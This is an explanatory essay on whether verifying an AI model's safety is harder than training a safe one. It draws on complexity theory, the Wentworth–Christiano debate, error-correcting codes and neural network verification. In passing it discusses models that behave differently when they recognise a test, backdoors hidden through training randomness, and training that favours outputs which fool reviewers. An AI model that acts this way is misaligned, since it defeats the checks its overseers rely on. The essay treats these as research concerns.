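# When verifying that a model is safe is harder than training a safe one

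## What is being compared when we compare making a safe model with checking one?

The two main parts of technical work on AI safety are making models that behave safely and checking whether a given model does. Some researchers now argue that checking is harder, although many people assume it is easier, much as marking an exam is easier than sitting it. Whether these researchers are right depends a good deal on what they mean by making and checking.

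In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the model on examples, scoring the outputs, adjusting the weights slightly to improve the scores, and repeating this a great many times. The developer chooses the examples and the scoring but doesn't write the weights by hand. Nobody can read the finished weights the way a programmer reads code, so a developer who has all of them may still not know what the model will do with a request that no one has tried.

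An alignment technique is a change to a model's training data, objective or procedure that is meant to make the model behave as intended. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people say which of two answers they prefer, and training steers the model towards the preferred kind. An evaluation, or eval, is a test of a trained model's behaviour or internals, used to judge whether the model is safe. In a simple eval, someone sends a model a thousand requests for help with a crime and counts how often it helps. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, follows an earlier survey in calling the training side "forward alignment" and the evaluation and governance of the resulting systems "backward alignment".

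Making a safe model and checking one both require someone to define "safe". Großmann doubts that anyone can do this for human values as a whole, since they differ between people and change over time, but grants that developers can state narrow targets, such as keeping an AI agent to a list of approved actions. The comparison makes sense only for stated targets. A safety property is a stated condition that a model's behaviour must meet on every input in a stated range. One example, though hard to word precisely, is that the model gives no working recipe for a nerve agent in response to any request up to a given length.

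### The two tasks

The construction task is to produce any one object x that has the property P. The verification task is to decide whether an object x that someone else made has P. "Harder" means taking more work, measured in computing steps in the theory and in money, labour and computing time in practice.

The builder has a large advantage because it gets to choose x. It can keep to designs that are easy to reason about, while a verifier has to check whatever x it is given.

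The builder's task can also become too easy. A program that answers every request with a blank page satisfies almost any safety property and is easy to write. The comparison is worth making only if P also requires the model to do its job, or if the builder has to make the model safe using the kind of training that produces useful models.

### Three meanings of "verify"

Suppose a factory press has a controller that reads sixty on/off sensors and decides whether the press may close. Sensor 1 turns on when a hand is under the plate. The safety property is that the press never closes while sensor 1 is on. Building a useful controller with this property is easy, however complicated the rest of the logic is, because the builder can add a last step that holds the press open whenever sensor 1 is on.

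Now suppose an inspector receives the controller as several million scrambled elementary operations, with no documentation. In one sense, verifying the controller means deciding whether it has the property by examining the controller alone. With sensor 1 on, the other fifty-nine sensors have 2<sup>59</sup> possible settings, and trying them all at a billion settings a second would take about eighteen years. Cleverer methods can check many such programs far sooner, but no known method is fast on all of them.

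The builder could instead hand over a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes the property easy to check. Here, the certificate might be a map of the scrambled program that marks where the last step is and shows that nothing after it changes the output. Verifying then means checking the map, which might take an afternoon.

People also say "verify" when they mean estimating a failure rate from samples. For example, the inspector might run a million random settings with sensor 1 on and find that the press stays open every time. That is good evidence that failures are rare among random settings, but very poor evidence that there are none. If exactly one of the 2<sup>59</sup> settings closes the press, the chance that the million trials included it is less than two in a trillion.

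The controller and the property being checked are the same throughout, but checking takes anywhere from a moment to eighteen years, depending on the method. The quick method also measures something different, namely how often the controller fails on inputs drawn in a certain way. Most evaluations of language models also rely on sampling, and they depend on the further assumption that the model behaves under test as it would elsewhere, which may not hold if the model can recognise a test.

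Exhaustive testing is hopeless for language models. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a network with a fixed input of L bits has 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, so the question is decidable in principle but intractable in practice. A hundred characters, at eight bits each, allow 2<sup>800</sup> inputs, a number with 241 digits.

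### Why one bad input is enough

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, writes the verification problem as a statement about all inputs. With f for the model, D for the range of inputs, and φ for the condition that an input and its output must meet, the statement to check is:

∀i ∈ D: φ(i, f(i))

In words, the model's output is acceptable for every input i in the range. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses the same form and calls a system perfectly safe if a measure of harm, applied to its output, is zero for every input.

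A single bad input refutes a statement of this kind, and whoever finds it can show it to others, who can check it by running the model. Good results, however many, don't prove the statement unless they cover every input in the range. Agarwal draws a comparison with a sorting program, which people trust completely because of an argument that covers every list, not because it has sorted many lists correctly.

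Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the work they require, has names for this lopsidedness. It counts a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. P (here a class, not a property) contains the yes-or-no questions that some fast method answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of whether two whole numbers have a common divisor larger than one. Euclid's method of repeated division answers this in at most about five divisions per decimal digit, so a pair of hundred-digit numbers needs no more than about 500.

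NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast method can check. One such question is whether a logical formula built from n basic statements comes out true for some assignment of true or false to those statements. Finding such an assignment may take a long search, but checking one is quick because it only requires putting in the values and working out the result.

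For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has a short, easily checked certificate. One such problem is whether the same formula is true under all 2<sup>n</sup> assignments. A single assignment that makes it false proves that the answer is "no". For a "yes" answer, nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every formula. One exists if and only if NP and coNP are the same class, which is an open question, though most theorists expect that they are not.

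Whether a model is safe is a coNP question, at least where inputs have limited length and a judge can quickly tell whether a single output is acceptable. Yao goes further and argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, meaning that it belongs to coNP and that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. This claim concerns the worst case, in which a method must handle any system the formalism allows. A particular model may be built in a way that makes it easy to check. Großmann, who is not optimistic about verification, also says that results of this kind do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

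The intuition that checking is easier than making comes partly from the open question of whether P equals NP. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, informally describes P = NP as the notion that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable". Most theorists think this is false, though P ≠ NP was still a conjecture when the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) discussed it in late November in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Even if they are right, the intuition covers questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates, and nobody has shown that whether a model is safe is generally such a question.

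### What a pass is worth

A verifier is sound if it never passes an object that lacks the property, and complete if it passes every object that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that fails everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. Achieving both with a feasible amount of resources is difficult.

Practical tests have neither property in full, so their users need to know two rates. The false pass rate is the share of unsafe models that a test passes. The base rate is the share of safe models among all the models a training method produces. A post on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, works through an example with invented figures. Only 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, and the test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned,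 and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

If the base rate were 90% instead, the same test would pass 810 aligned models and 10 misaligned ones, and a pass would mean a chance of almost 99%. The test has not improved at all. The post also considers a gloomier case, with a base rate of 1% and a test that aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, and there a pass raises the chance to a mere 2%. How much a developer can learn from checking therefore depends on how good the making was. (All these sums assume that the developer trains first and tests afterwards. They fail if the training itself pushes the model towards passing the test.)

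### Making, knowing, and checking answers

A developer can make a safe model without knowing that it is safe. Agarwal says explicitly that limits on certification are not limits on building well-behaved systems, and that present methods often produce them. In the press example, the builder made a safe program and knew it was safe, because the program's last step is also the reason the property holds. Melo and colleagues want AI developers to work this way. They argue that no general test can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned, for the same reason that no general test can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. But a developer can start with provably aligned components, combine them only by operations that preserve alignment, and so build any number of provably aligned systems. Ordinary training may produce safe weights, but it does not also produce an argument that they are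 safe.

"Training a safe model" can mean two things. It can mean training a model and having good grounds to believe it is safe. That task already includes some verification, so it would be odd to call the verification harder than the whole. It can also mean training a model that is in fact safe, whether or not anyone can tell. The claim that verification is harder than training is interesting on this second reading. But anyone who says that training easily produces safe models must have counted some, which requires a way of checking whether a model is safe.

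Checking a model also differs from checking one of its answers, because it concerns every output the model could give. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Both came with a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem holds whether or not the model that wrote the proof is trustworthy. But the accepted proof is no evidence of what that model would do with other requests.

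The gap closes if someone can check every answer before it takes effect. Melo and colleagues describe a system in which a judge program examines each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy output. If the model always finishes its computation, the combined system satisfies the judge on all inputs, even though nobody has verified the model itself. They concede that the main difficulty is writing the judge. Writing one is far easier for a mathematical proof than for advice or a long series of actions on a company's network.

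### The claim in three strengths

The weak form of the claim is that verifying safety is harder than producing it for some models and some safety properties. The scrambled press controller is enough to make this plausible. Making it safe took one added step, but nobody has a method for quickly confirming the safety of every such program from the scrambled code alone.

The middle form of the claim is that, for the models developers now train and the safety properties they care about, showing that a model is safe takes more work than making it safe. Worst-case theorems cannot settle this, because today's models were neither constructed as worst cases nor built from proven parts. The evidence has to come from what training achieves, what tests and proofs establish, and how much work each takes.

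The strong form of the claim is that verification is always harder than training. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a similar claim, that "no verifier can be infallible, complete, and tractable". But this is a limit on a single procedure that has to handle every system. It doesn't compare verification with the difficulty of training, and it allows that some individual models are easy to check. Counterexamples to the strong form are also easy to find. Suppose the stated range contains only one input, a request that the model must decline. If the model always gives the same output to the same input, one run shows whether it declines, while training a useful model to do so may still take a lot of work.

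## When is checking easier than making, and when is it harder?

People who expect checking to be easier usually cite NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Solving a sudoku takes far longer than checking someone else's solution, and if P ≠ NP, as most theorists think, many mathematical problems have the same gap. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) generalized this to "evaluation is easier than generation" and gave it as one of five reasons for confidence in OpenAI's research plan, in which AI systems would produce most of the alignment research and people would concentrate on judging it.

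Leike also gives examples from outside mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. The best figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about twelve to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree about 62% of the time. Even when two committees agree, both could be wrong.

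Leike also lists exceptions, where checking is harder than making. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether an apparently meaningless file is an encrypted dog picture. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei writes that tasks that are easier to check than to do are almost everywhere, but that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

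### A program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that using NP to argue that checking is easier than making is nearly circular. NP contains only problems where checking is easy, so P ≠ NP means that checking a solution to those problems is often easier than finding one, but it implies nothing about problems where checking is hard.

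Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is easy, such as one that prints "hello" and then stops. But no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when it reads its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. When D reads its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs "runs forever", so H is wrong about D.

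Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it and others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose that a program which never outputs anything lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. To find out whether some program M halts, write a new program that first runs M, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like G. If M halts, the new program has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could decide the property would therefore decide halting as well, which is impossible. (If silent programs do have the property, the same trick works with a G that lacks it.)

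These theorems matter less here than people sometimes suggest. They don't apply to language models whose inputs have limited length, for which safety is decidable in principle. Even for halting, a checker can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. The difficulty is that, if the program is still running, there is no general way to tell when to give up.

Making is also suspiciously easy in Wentworth's example. Whatever the property, some program has it, and anyone who knows one such program can copy it. This is the same problem as with the program that answers every request with a blank page. Wentworth's example refutes the principle that checking is always easier, but people who replied to the post asked whether it matters for anything useful.

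### Sending back whatever looks doubtful

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the post that the hard cases are borderline ones and that nobody has to accept them. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The maker can pile up twelve inches. A checker who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to verify it, but can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts may receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. They can reject it and ask for a simpler one.

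Christiano describes a verifier that is sound but far from complete. For example, another commenter suggested passing only programs with no loops or recursive calls, all of which halt. This test rejects a huge number of good programs, but a cooperative maker can accept that.

Wentworth replied that borderline cases were never the main problem. Checking gets hard when it has to cover every possible input, especially when an adversary may be looking for a case that fools the checker. Asking such an adversary to try again seems like a weak safeguard.

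Which of them is right depends on whether the test is sound. An adversary can submit a million programs to the no-loops test without getting a bad one through. But if the test is a reviewer who misses one bad program in a hundred, an adversary with a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past. Christiano's reply works where there is a sound test that something useful can pass. Such a test exists for short programs, and the next section covers whether one exists for trained networks.

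Wentworth then claimed that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that if missing one meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

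Christiano also pointed out that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has found it. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and Christiano reported that laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly when someone points them out. So AI systems could search for flaws, and people could check the ones they report. Wentworth didn't find this reassuring, because some flaws would be too subtle for people to recognise even after an explanation. Christiano replied that in software, people can settle whether a flaw is real by carrying out the attack and seeing whether it works.

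I side with Christiano on confirming flaws. Whether a model is safe on every input is a coNP question, so one bad input is a short certificate that the answer is "no". But another commenter asked what happens after the AI reports a flaw and the developers fix it. The AI looks again, and eventually it reports nothing more. Its silence is evidence of safety only if it would have found and reported any remaining flaw, and there is no short certificate for that. Christiano and Wentworth can both be right here, since confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, and ruling out all flaws is harder than either.

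### When the checker can redo the work

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, objected on different grounds. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions about a given object x. Kosoy supposes that an algorithm A finds a proof whenever the answer is "yes" and reports failure otherwise. Then the same problem also has a proof system in which every "proof" is blank and the checker verifies it by running A on x. Checking in this system takes no more work than finding proofs did in the original one. So if we can choose any proof system, checking is never harder than solving.

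The argument is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the halting example, because "solving" means something else in it. Kosoy's solver has to give the right answer about whatever x comes along. Wentworth's maker only has to come up with one x that has the property, and gets to choose which. Kosoy's result is therefore an upper limit on the verification task in terms of deciding the same question, and it doesn't involve the construction task at all. (For halting, the algorithm A doesn't exist in the first place.)

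If a task has only one right answer, checking can't be much harder than making, because the checker can redo the task and compare. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as long as adding. This method fails when a task has many right answers. Two training runs that start from different random weights will end with different weights, and comparing them number by number doesn't show whether either model is safe. If the checker repeats a run with the same random choices and gets the same weights, that confirms the model came from that run, but not how it behaves.

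### Demanding a proof

The most practical reply in the discussion was that the maker in Wentworth's example hasn't finished the job. Someone who claims that a program halts should have to supply a proof, and the checker can send back any proof that is too hard to follow. Another commenter made a related point about the word "verify". There is no general way to determine whether a program computes a certain function, but it is easy to check whether a given text is a valid proof that it does.

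This removes the difficulty whenever the maker has a proof to give. A later section covers how far AI developers can supply one. But a proof helps the checker only if somebody can write down the property to be proved. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth imagines an AI that presents a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is the best choice for the buyer's long-term values. The buyer can't use the proof, because it rests on an assumption about those values and the buyer can't tell whether the assumption is right. The problem is milder for software, but Wentworth thinks that stating in a formal language what a program should do is often at least as much work as writing the program.

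One commenter there distinguished problems that take a lot of computing from problems that aren't well defined. Counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula is well defined but takes a great deal of computing. Choosing a fridge isn't well defined, so complexity theory doesn't apply to it, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

### Chairs, air conditioners and delegated research

Christiano and Wentworth had argued about this earlier in 2022, in the comments under Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to build an AI that does alignment research. Wentworth objected that selecting research for looking good to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. Christiano thought the difficulty of checking varies by field. He thought recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, and that alignment seemed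 to be somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that checking is easy in those fields because they have robust formulations of their main concepts, which alignment doesn't have yet.

Leike raised a serious challenge to Wentworth's side: if judging alignment proposals were as hard as writing them, human researchers would be in trouble even without AI, because someone who found a correct solution couldn't convince anyone else. A commenter on Leike's proposal thought the more likely danger was that people are too easily convinced.

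The same commenter gave the example of AES, a cryptographic standard. Recognising a good cipher may well be easier than designing one, but only after decades of research on how to attack ciphers. The commenter guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what a good cipher looks like, and there is still no proof that AES is secure. Wei notes something similar about answer keys and test suites, which make checking fast once somebody has prepared them. Checking can look easier than it is if this earlier work isn't counted.

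In the 2024 post, Wentworth traced most of the disagreement to a belief that verification is generally easy, and used household goods as a counterexample. Wentworth argued that people who thoroughly research any object in their house will usually find that it is bad in ways they never noticed and would have paid to fix. A desk chair may feel fine in the shop and cause a sore neck months later, and its owner may never connect the two. Wentworth expects AI-written alignment research to be bad in the same way.

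Wentworth had tested one such product in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). Many portable air conditioners have a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window. Adding a second hose to draw in outside air costs about $20. Wentworth predicted that this would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by at least half, and Christiano predicted 33–43%. The measured increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% on high. Wentworth then compared the results with a run in which the machine was off, and by that measure the second hose roughly doubled the cooling, from 2.6°F to 5.1°F. Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of this second analysis, which wasn't in the preregistered plan. Still, despite their care, Wentworth and Christiano had settled on a measurement that mostly missed what they wanted to know.

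Christiano didn't reply to the 2024 post, but other people did. One said that it is much easier to tell that a chair is comfortable than to make a chair. Another said that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is easy, when only the claim that it is easier than generation matters for delegation. I think this is right as far as the comparison goes. The air-conditioner test was fiddly, but still much less work than designing and building an air conditioner. Wentworth's examples are evidence that checking can be hard, but they don't show whether making is even harder.

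Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it and nobody can check it. That is also right, and it bears on whether to trust delegated work at all. That decision doesn't depend on whether checking or making is harder.

Everyday experience is also a poor guide because, as Wentworth argued under the halting post, people mostly pay others to do things that they can check. The jobs and products they come across are therefore not a fair sample of all tasks. Asking what could put the checker at a disadvantage is a better way to find where checking is harder. At least three things can do so, and they call for different remedies.

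### The maker knows something the checker doesn't

One reply to Wentworth proposed semiprimes, numbers with exactly two prime factors, as a better example than halting. A computer can quickly make a large semiprime by testing random 300-digit numbers until it finds two primes, then multiplying them. About one in 690 of those numbers is prime, and there are fast tests for primality. But someone who receives only the 600-digit product can't easily tell whether it has two prime factors or, for example, three of 200 digits each. The only known way to find out on an ordinary computer is to factor the number, which is slow.

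The maker can fix this by handing over the two factors. The checker tests that each is prime, multiplies them and compares the result with the original number. Leike's encrypted dog example works the same way, with the decryption key in place of the factors.

Another reply generalises this. If a fast procedure uses N random bits to make good objects, a checker who doesn't know the bits may have to try up to 2<sup>N</sup> possibilities. A checker who knows them can rerun the procedure once and see whether it produces the same object. If the procedure produces only good objects, the bits therefore serve as a certificate that the object is good, and the checker is at a disadvantage only while the maker keeps them secret.

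Leike mentions that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The person who planted it can demonstrate it in seconds, but an inspector who doesn't know the input will miss it, and a maker with something to hide will keep that input secret.

### The maker stays where things are easy

A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post pointed out that you control how you generate things but not how others do. Someone who writes a program can stick to constructions they understand, while someone who checks programs has to deal with whatever other people send in. The builder of the press controller had this advantage over the inspector.

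The remedy here is to restrict what makers may submit. HTML, the language of web pages, can contain code that attacks a site's visitors, and it is hard to verify that a given piece of HTML is harmless. Another commenter observed that many websites avoid this problem by accepting only a much simpler notation from users, for bold text, links and so on, and generating the HTML themselves.

Users of such a site lose whatever the simple notation can't express. That hardly matters for a comment box. Building AI only from provably aligned components, as Melo and colleagues propose, would also limit what the system can do, and the loss could be very large, since nobody has built a capable language model that way.

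### The maker draws at random and nearly everything is good

Checking can also be harder than making even when the maker has no special knowledge. The clearest example comes from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits flip on the way.

A code that turns each 500-bit message into a 1,000-bit codeword has length 1,000 and rate 1/2, where the rate is the message length divided by the codeword length. If the code is linear, each codeword bit is the sum, without carrying, of a fixed selection of message bits. A 500-by-1,000 table of zeros and ones records these selections and defines the whole code.

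The number of errors a code can correct depends on its minimum distance, the smallest number of places in which two different codewords differ. If the minimum distance is above 100, the receiver can correct any 50 flipped bits. That condition is a claim about every pair of codewords, so it has the same form as a safety property, and a single pair that differs in 100 or fewer places refutes it.

To make such a code, toss a coin for every entry in the table. Trevisan, in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, gives the standard proof that random linear codes are good, and it is short. In a linear code, the difference between two codewords is itself a codeword. The minimum distance is therefore the smallest number of ones in the codeword of any message other than all zeros. Because the table is random, the codeword of each such message is equally likely to be any of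 the 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of 1,000 bits. At most 2<sup>1000·H(0.1)</sup> of these strings have 100 ones or fewer, where

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

and H(0.1) is about 0.469. So the chance that a given message has a codeword with so few ones is at most 2<sup>469</sup> / 2<sup>1000</sup> = 2<sup>−531</sup>. There are fewer than 2<sup>500</sup> messages to worry about, and the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. (Mathematicians call this the union bound.) Hence

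Pr(minimum distance ≤ 100) < 2<sup>500</sup> × 2<sup>−531</sup> = 2<sup>−31</sup>,

which is about one in two billion. Half a million coin tosses almost certainly produce a good code.

Someone else who is given the finished table could check whether its minimum distance is above 100 by going through all 2<sup>500</sup> codewords, but at a billion a second this would take about 10<sup>134</sup> years. Better searches take far fewer steps, but no known search is fast. Vardy (1997) proved in *The intractability of computing the minimum distance of a code* that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every code would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Three other researchers had conjectured in 1978 that the problem was NP-hard.

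Even a rough estimate of the minimum distance is hard to compute. Dumer, Micciancio and Sudan, in *Hardness of Approximating the Minimum Distance of a Linear Code*, proved that no fast randomised method can estimate it to within any constant factor unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method. Later proofs, cited in *The Code Distortion Problem* (2026), don't rely on randomness and show that such estimates are NP-hard. *On the hardness of approximating minimum distances of quantum codes* (2025) proves that the problem remains NP-hard for codes of rate 1/2, the rate in this example.

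These theorems all concern the worst case, and a random code is not a worst case. Some fast method might handle nearly all random codes and fail only on rare, contrived ones. Dumer and colleagues point out that such a method would make it simple to construct good codes with certainty, because one could pick a table at random, check it, and pick again if it failed. They knew of no efficient way even to put a lower limit on the distance of a random code.

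*Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (Cheraghchi, 2011) explains that, under a plausible assumption about computation, a fast program that makes no random choices can print a fairly short list of codes, nearly all of which are as good as random ones. A code picked at random from the list is almost certainly good. But Cheraghchi knew of no efficient way to get a single code from the list that is certain to be good, because checking the candidates one by one is intractable.

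A maker who tossed the coins can't help the checker the way the maker of a semiprime can, because all the coin tosses are already in the table. But the maker knows how the code came about, and that justifies more confidence than any test the checker could feasibly run. In the 2022 discussion, Wentworth similarly said that people who write their own alignment proposals can "trust the process, rather than just the output".

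Someone who only receives the table can't have that confidence. A dishonest supplier could choose one codeword with only 90 ones, fill in the rest at random, and scramble the result, and no known fast method would detect the fraud. To be confident, the recipient has to watch the coin tosses or make a new code.

In one case, checking is impossible even though making is easy. A string of bits is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string prints it. Fewer than one in a million strings of 1,000 bits have a program shorter than 980 bits, because there are so few short programs, so coin tosses almost always produce an incompressible string. But Gregory Chaitin proved that for any sound system of axioms there is a limit L such that the system can't prove that any particular string's shortest program is longer than L bits. If it could prove this for arbitrarily large values, a short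 program could search through all proofs, find the first string proved to need, say, a billion bits, and print it. This would be a contradiction, because the program is itself far shorter than a billion bits. Nearly all strings much longer than L are incompressible, but the system can't prove this for any of them, however much computing time is available.

### Is a trained model like a random code?

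In principle, a developer could make safe models easily and have excellent grounds for trusting them, even if nobody could verify one after training. This would require a proof that a training run amounts to a draw from a pool of useful models in which nearly all are safe. Nobody has proved such a theorem for language model training.

The proof for codes also suggests what such a theorem would require. It works because we can calculate exactly the chance that a given message has a bad codeword, and because that chance, 2<sup>−531</sup>, is so small that its sum over 2<sup>500</sup> messages is still close to zero. A model has 2<sup>800</sup> possible inputs of a hundred characters. To use the same method, we would have to show that, for each input, the chance that training produces a model that fails on it is well below 2<sup>−800</sup>. No experiment could measure a chance that small, and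 nobody can calculate it without a usable description of how likely training is to produce each possible set of weights, which we don't have. Failures on similar inputs tend to occur together, so a cleverer proof might work with a weaker bound, but it would still need some such description and a precise definition of "safe".

A coin toss is also unaffected by how anyone will check the code, whereas training favours whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that only looks good to the scorer. A commenter in the 2022 discussion illustrated this worry with invented numbers for written research proposals. If 2<sup>200</sup> possible proposals look promising to a human reviewer and only 2<sup>100</sup> of those are correct, a proposal picked at random from the promising ones has a one in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of being correct. Those odds are nearly the reverse of the odds for the random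 code. Wentworth made a similar counting argument, and Christiano objected that it would apply equally to proposals by human researchers, some of whose work is good. People and training procedures don't pick at random from everything that looks promising.

So the base rate of safe models could be close to one or close to zero, and we can't find out which by counting possible models. We can derive the base rate for random codes mathematically, without examining any, but at present the only way to estimate it for trained models is to train some and test them.

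## How hard is it to prove a property of a trained network?

Testing a network shows only how it behaves on the inputs tested. A network verifier is a program that takes the network's weights, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition. If it doesn't succeed, it may find an input that breaks the condition or run out of time.

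Verifiers work best on networks built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the sum. If the sum is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0.

### A small proof

Take two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1, and the network

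y = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>).

The two units are never both on, so y is the distance between x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> and can't exceed 1. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, tracks only the lowest and highest value each number could have. Since x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's does too, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores the fact that the two units can't both output 1 for the same input.

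Splitting into cases recovers the bound y ≤ 1. If x<sub>1</sub> ≥ x<sub>2</sub>, the second unit is off and y = x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 1. If x<sub>1</sub> < x<sub>2</sub>, the first unit is off and y = x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs.

The same approach works for any network of this kind. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and a standard fast technique called linear programming finds its exact maximum. But the number of cases can double with every unit, so n units may need 2<sup>n</sup> cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 units each, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest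 between verifiers. That many units allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> on/off patterns.

Good verifiers avoid most of these cases by using sloping lines as bounds instead of constants. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applied to both units, this gives

y ≤ (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2 + (x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without any splitting. Now add a third unit, ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1), to the sum. The true maximum is still 1, but intervals give 3 and sloping lines give 2. Splitting on whether x<sub>1</sub> ≥ x<sub>2</sub> lowers the sloping-line bound to 1.5 in both cases, so two cases are enough instead of eight. Splitting on the third unit first would have left one case with a bound of 2. Researchers call this combination of splitting and bounding "branch and bound", and much of the skill lies in choosing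 what to split.

### A network can hide a logic puzzle

Branch and bound is fast on many networks, but no known method is fast on all of them, because even a small network can encode a hard problem.

In 3-SAT, the problem is to find out whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 if that clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. The total reaches the number of clauses only if the assignment satisfies all of them, so anyone who can tell whether the output ever gets that high can solve the puzzle.

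Because the inputs are real numbers, setting them all to one half would satisfy the example clause without making any variable true or false. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, rule this out by using two more units per input to compute |x − ½| − ½ and requiring the result to be 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. They found that the corresponding step in an earlier proof, by Katz and others, didn't work.

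Their theorem is about reachability, or whether any input in a region leads to an output in a given set. This problem is NP-complete, and it is NP-hard even for networks with one layer of units and a single output. A list of which units are on is enough to certify a "yes", because linear programming can then check whether a suitable input exists. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, since every possible list can be tried.

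Proving safety means proving that no input reaches a bad output, which is coNP-hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved this in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any input region with some interior. The difficulty therefore comes from the network, and shrinking the region doesn't remove it. The problem is easier with few input dimensions, because a single layer of m units divides a d-dimensional input space into at most roughly m<sup>d</sup> pieces. With two input dimensions, 300 units give at most 45,151 pieces to check.

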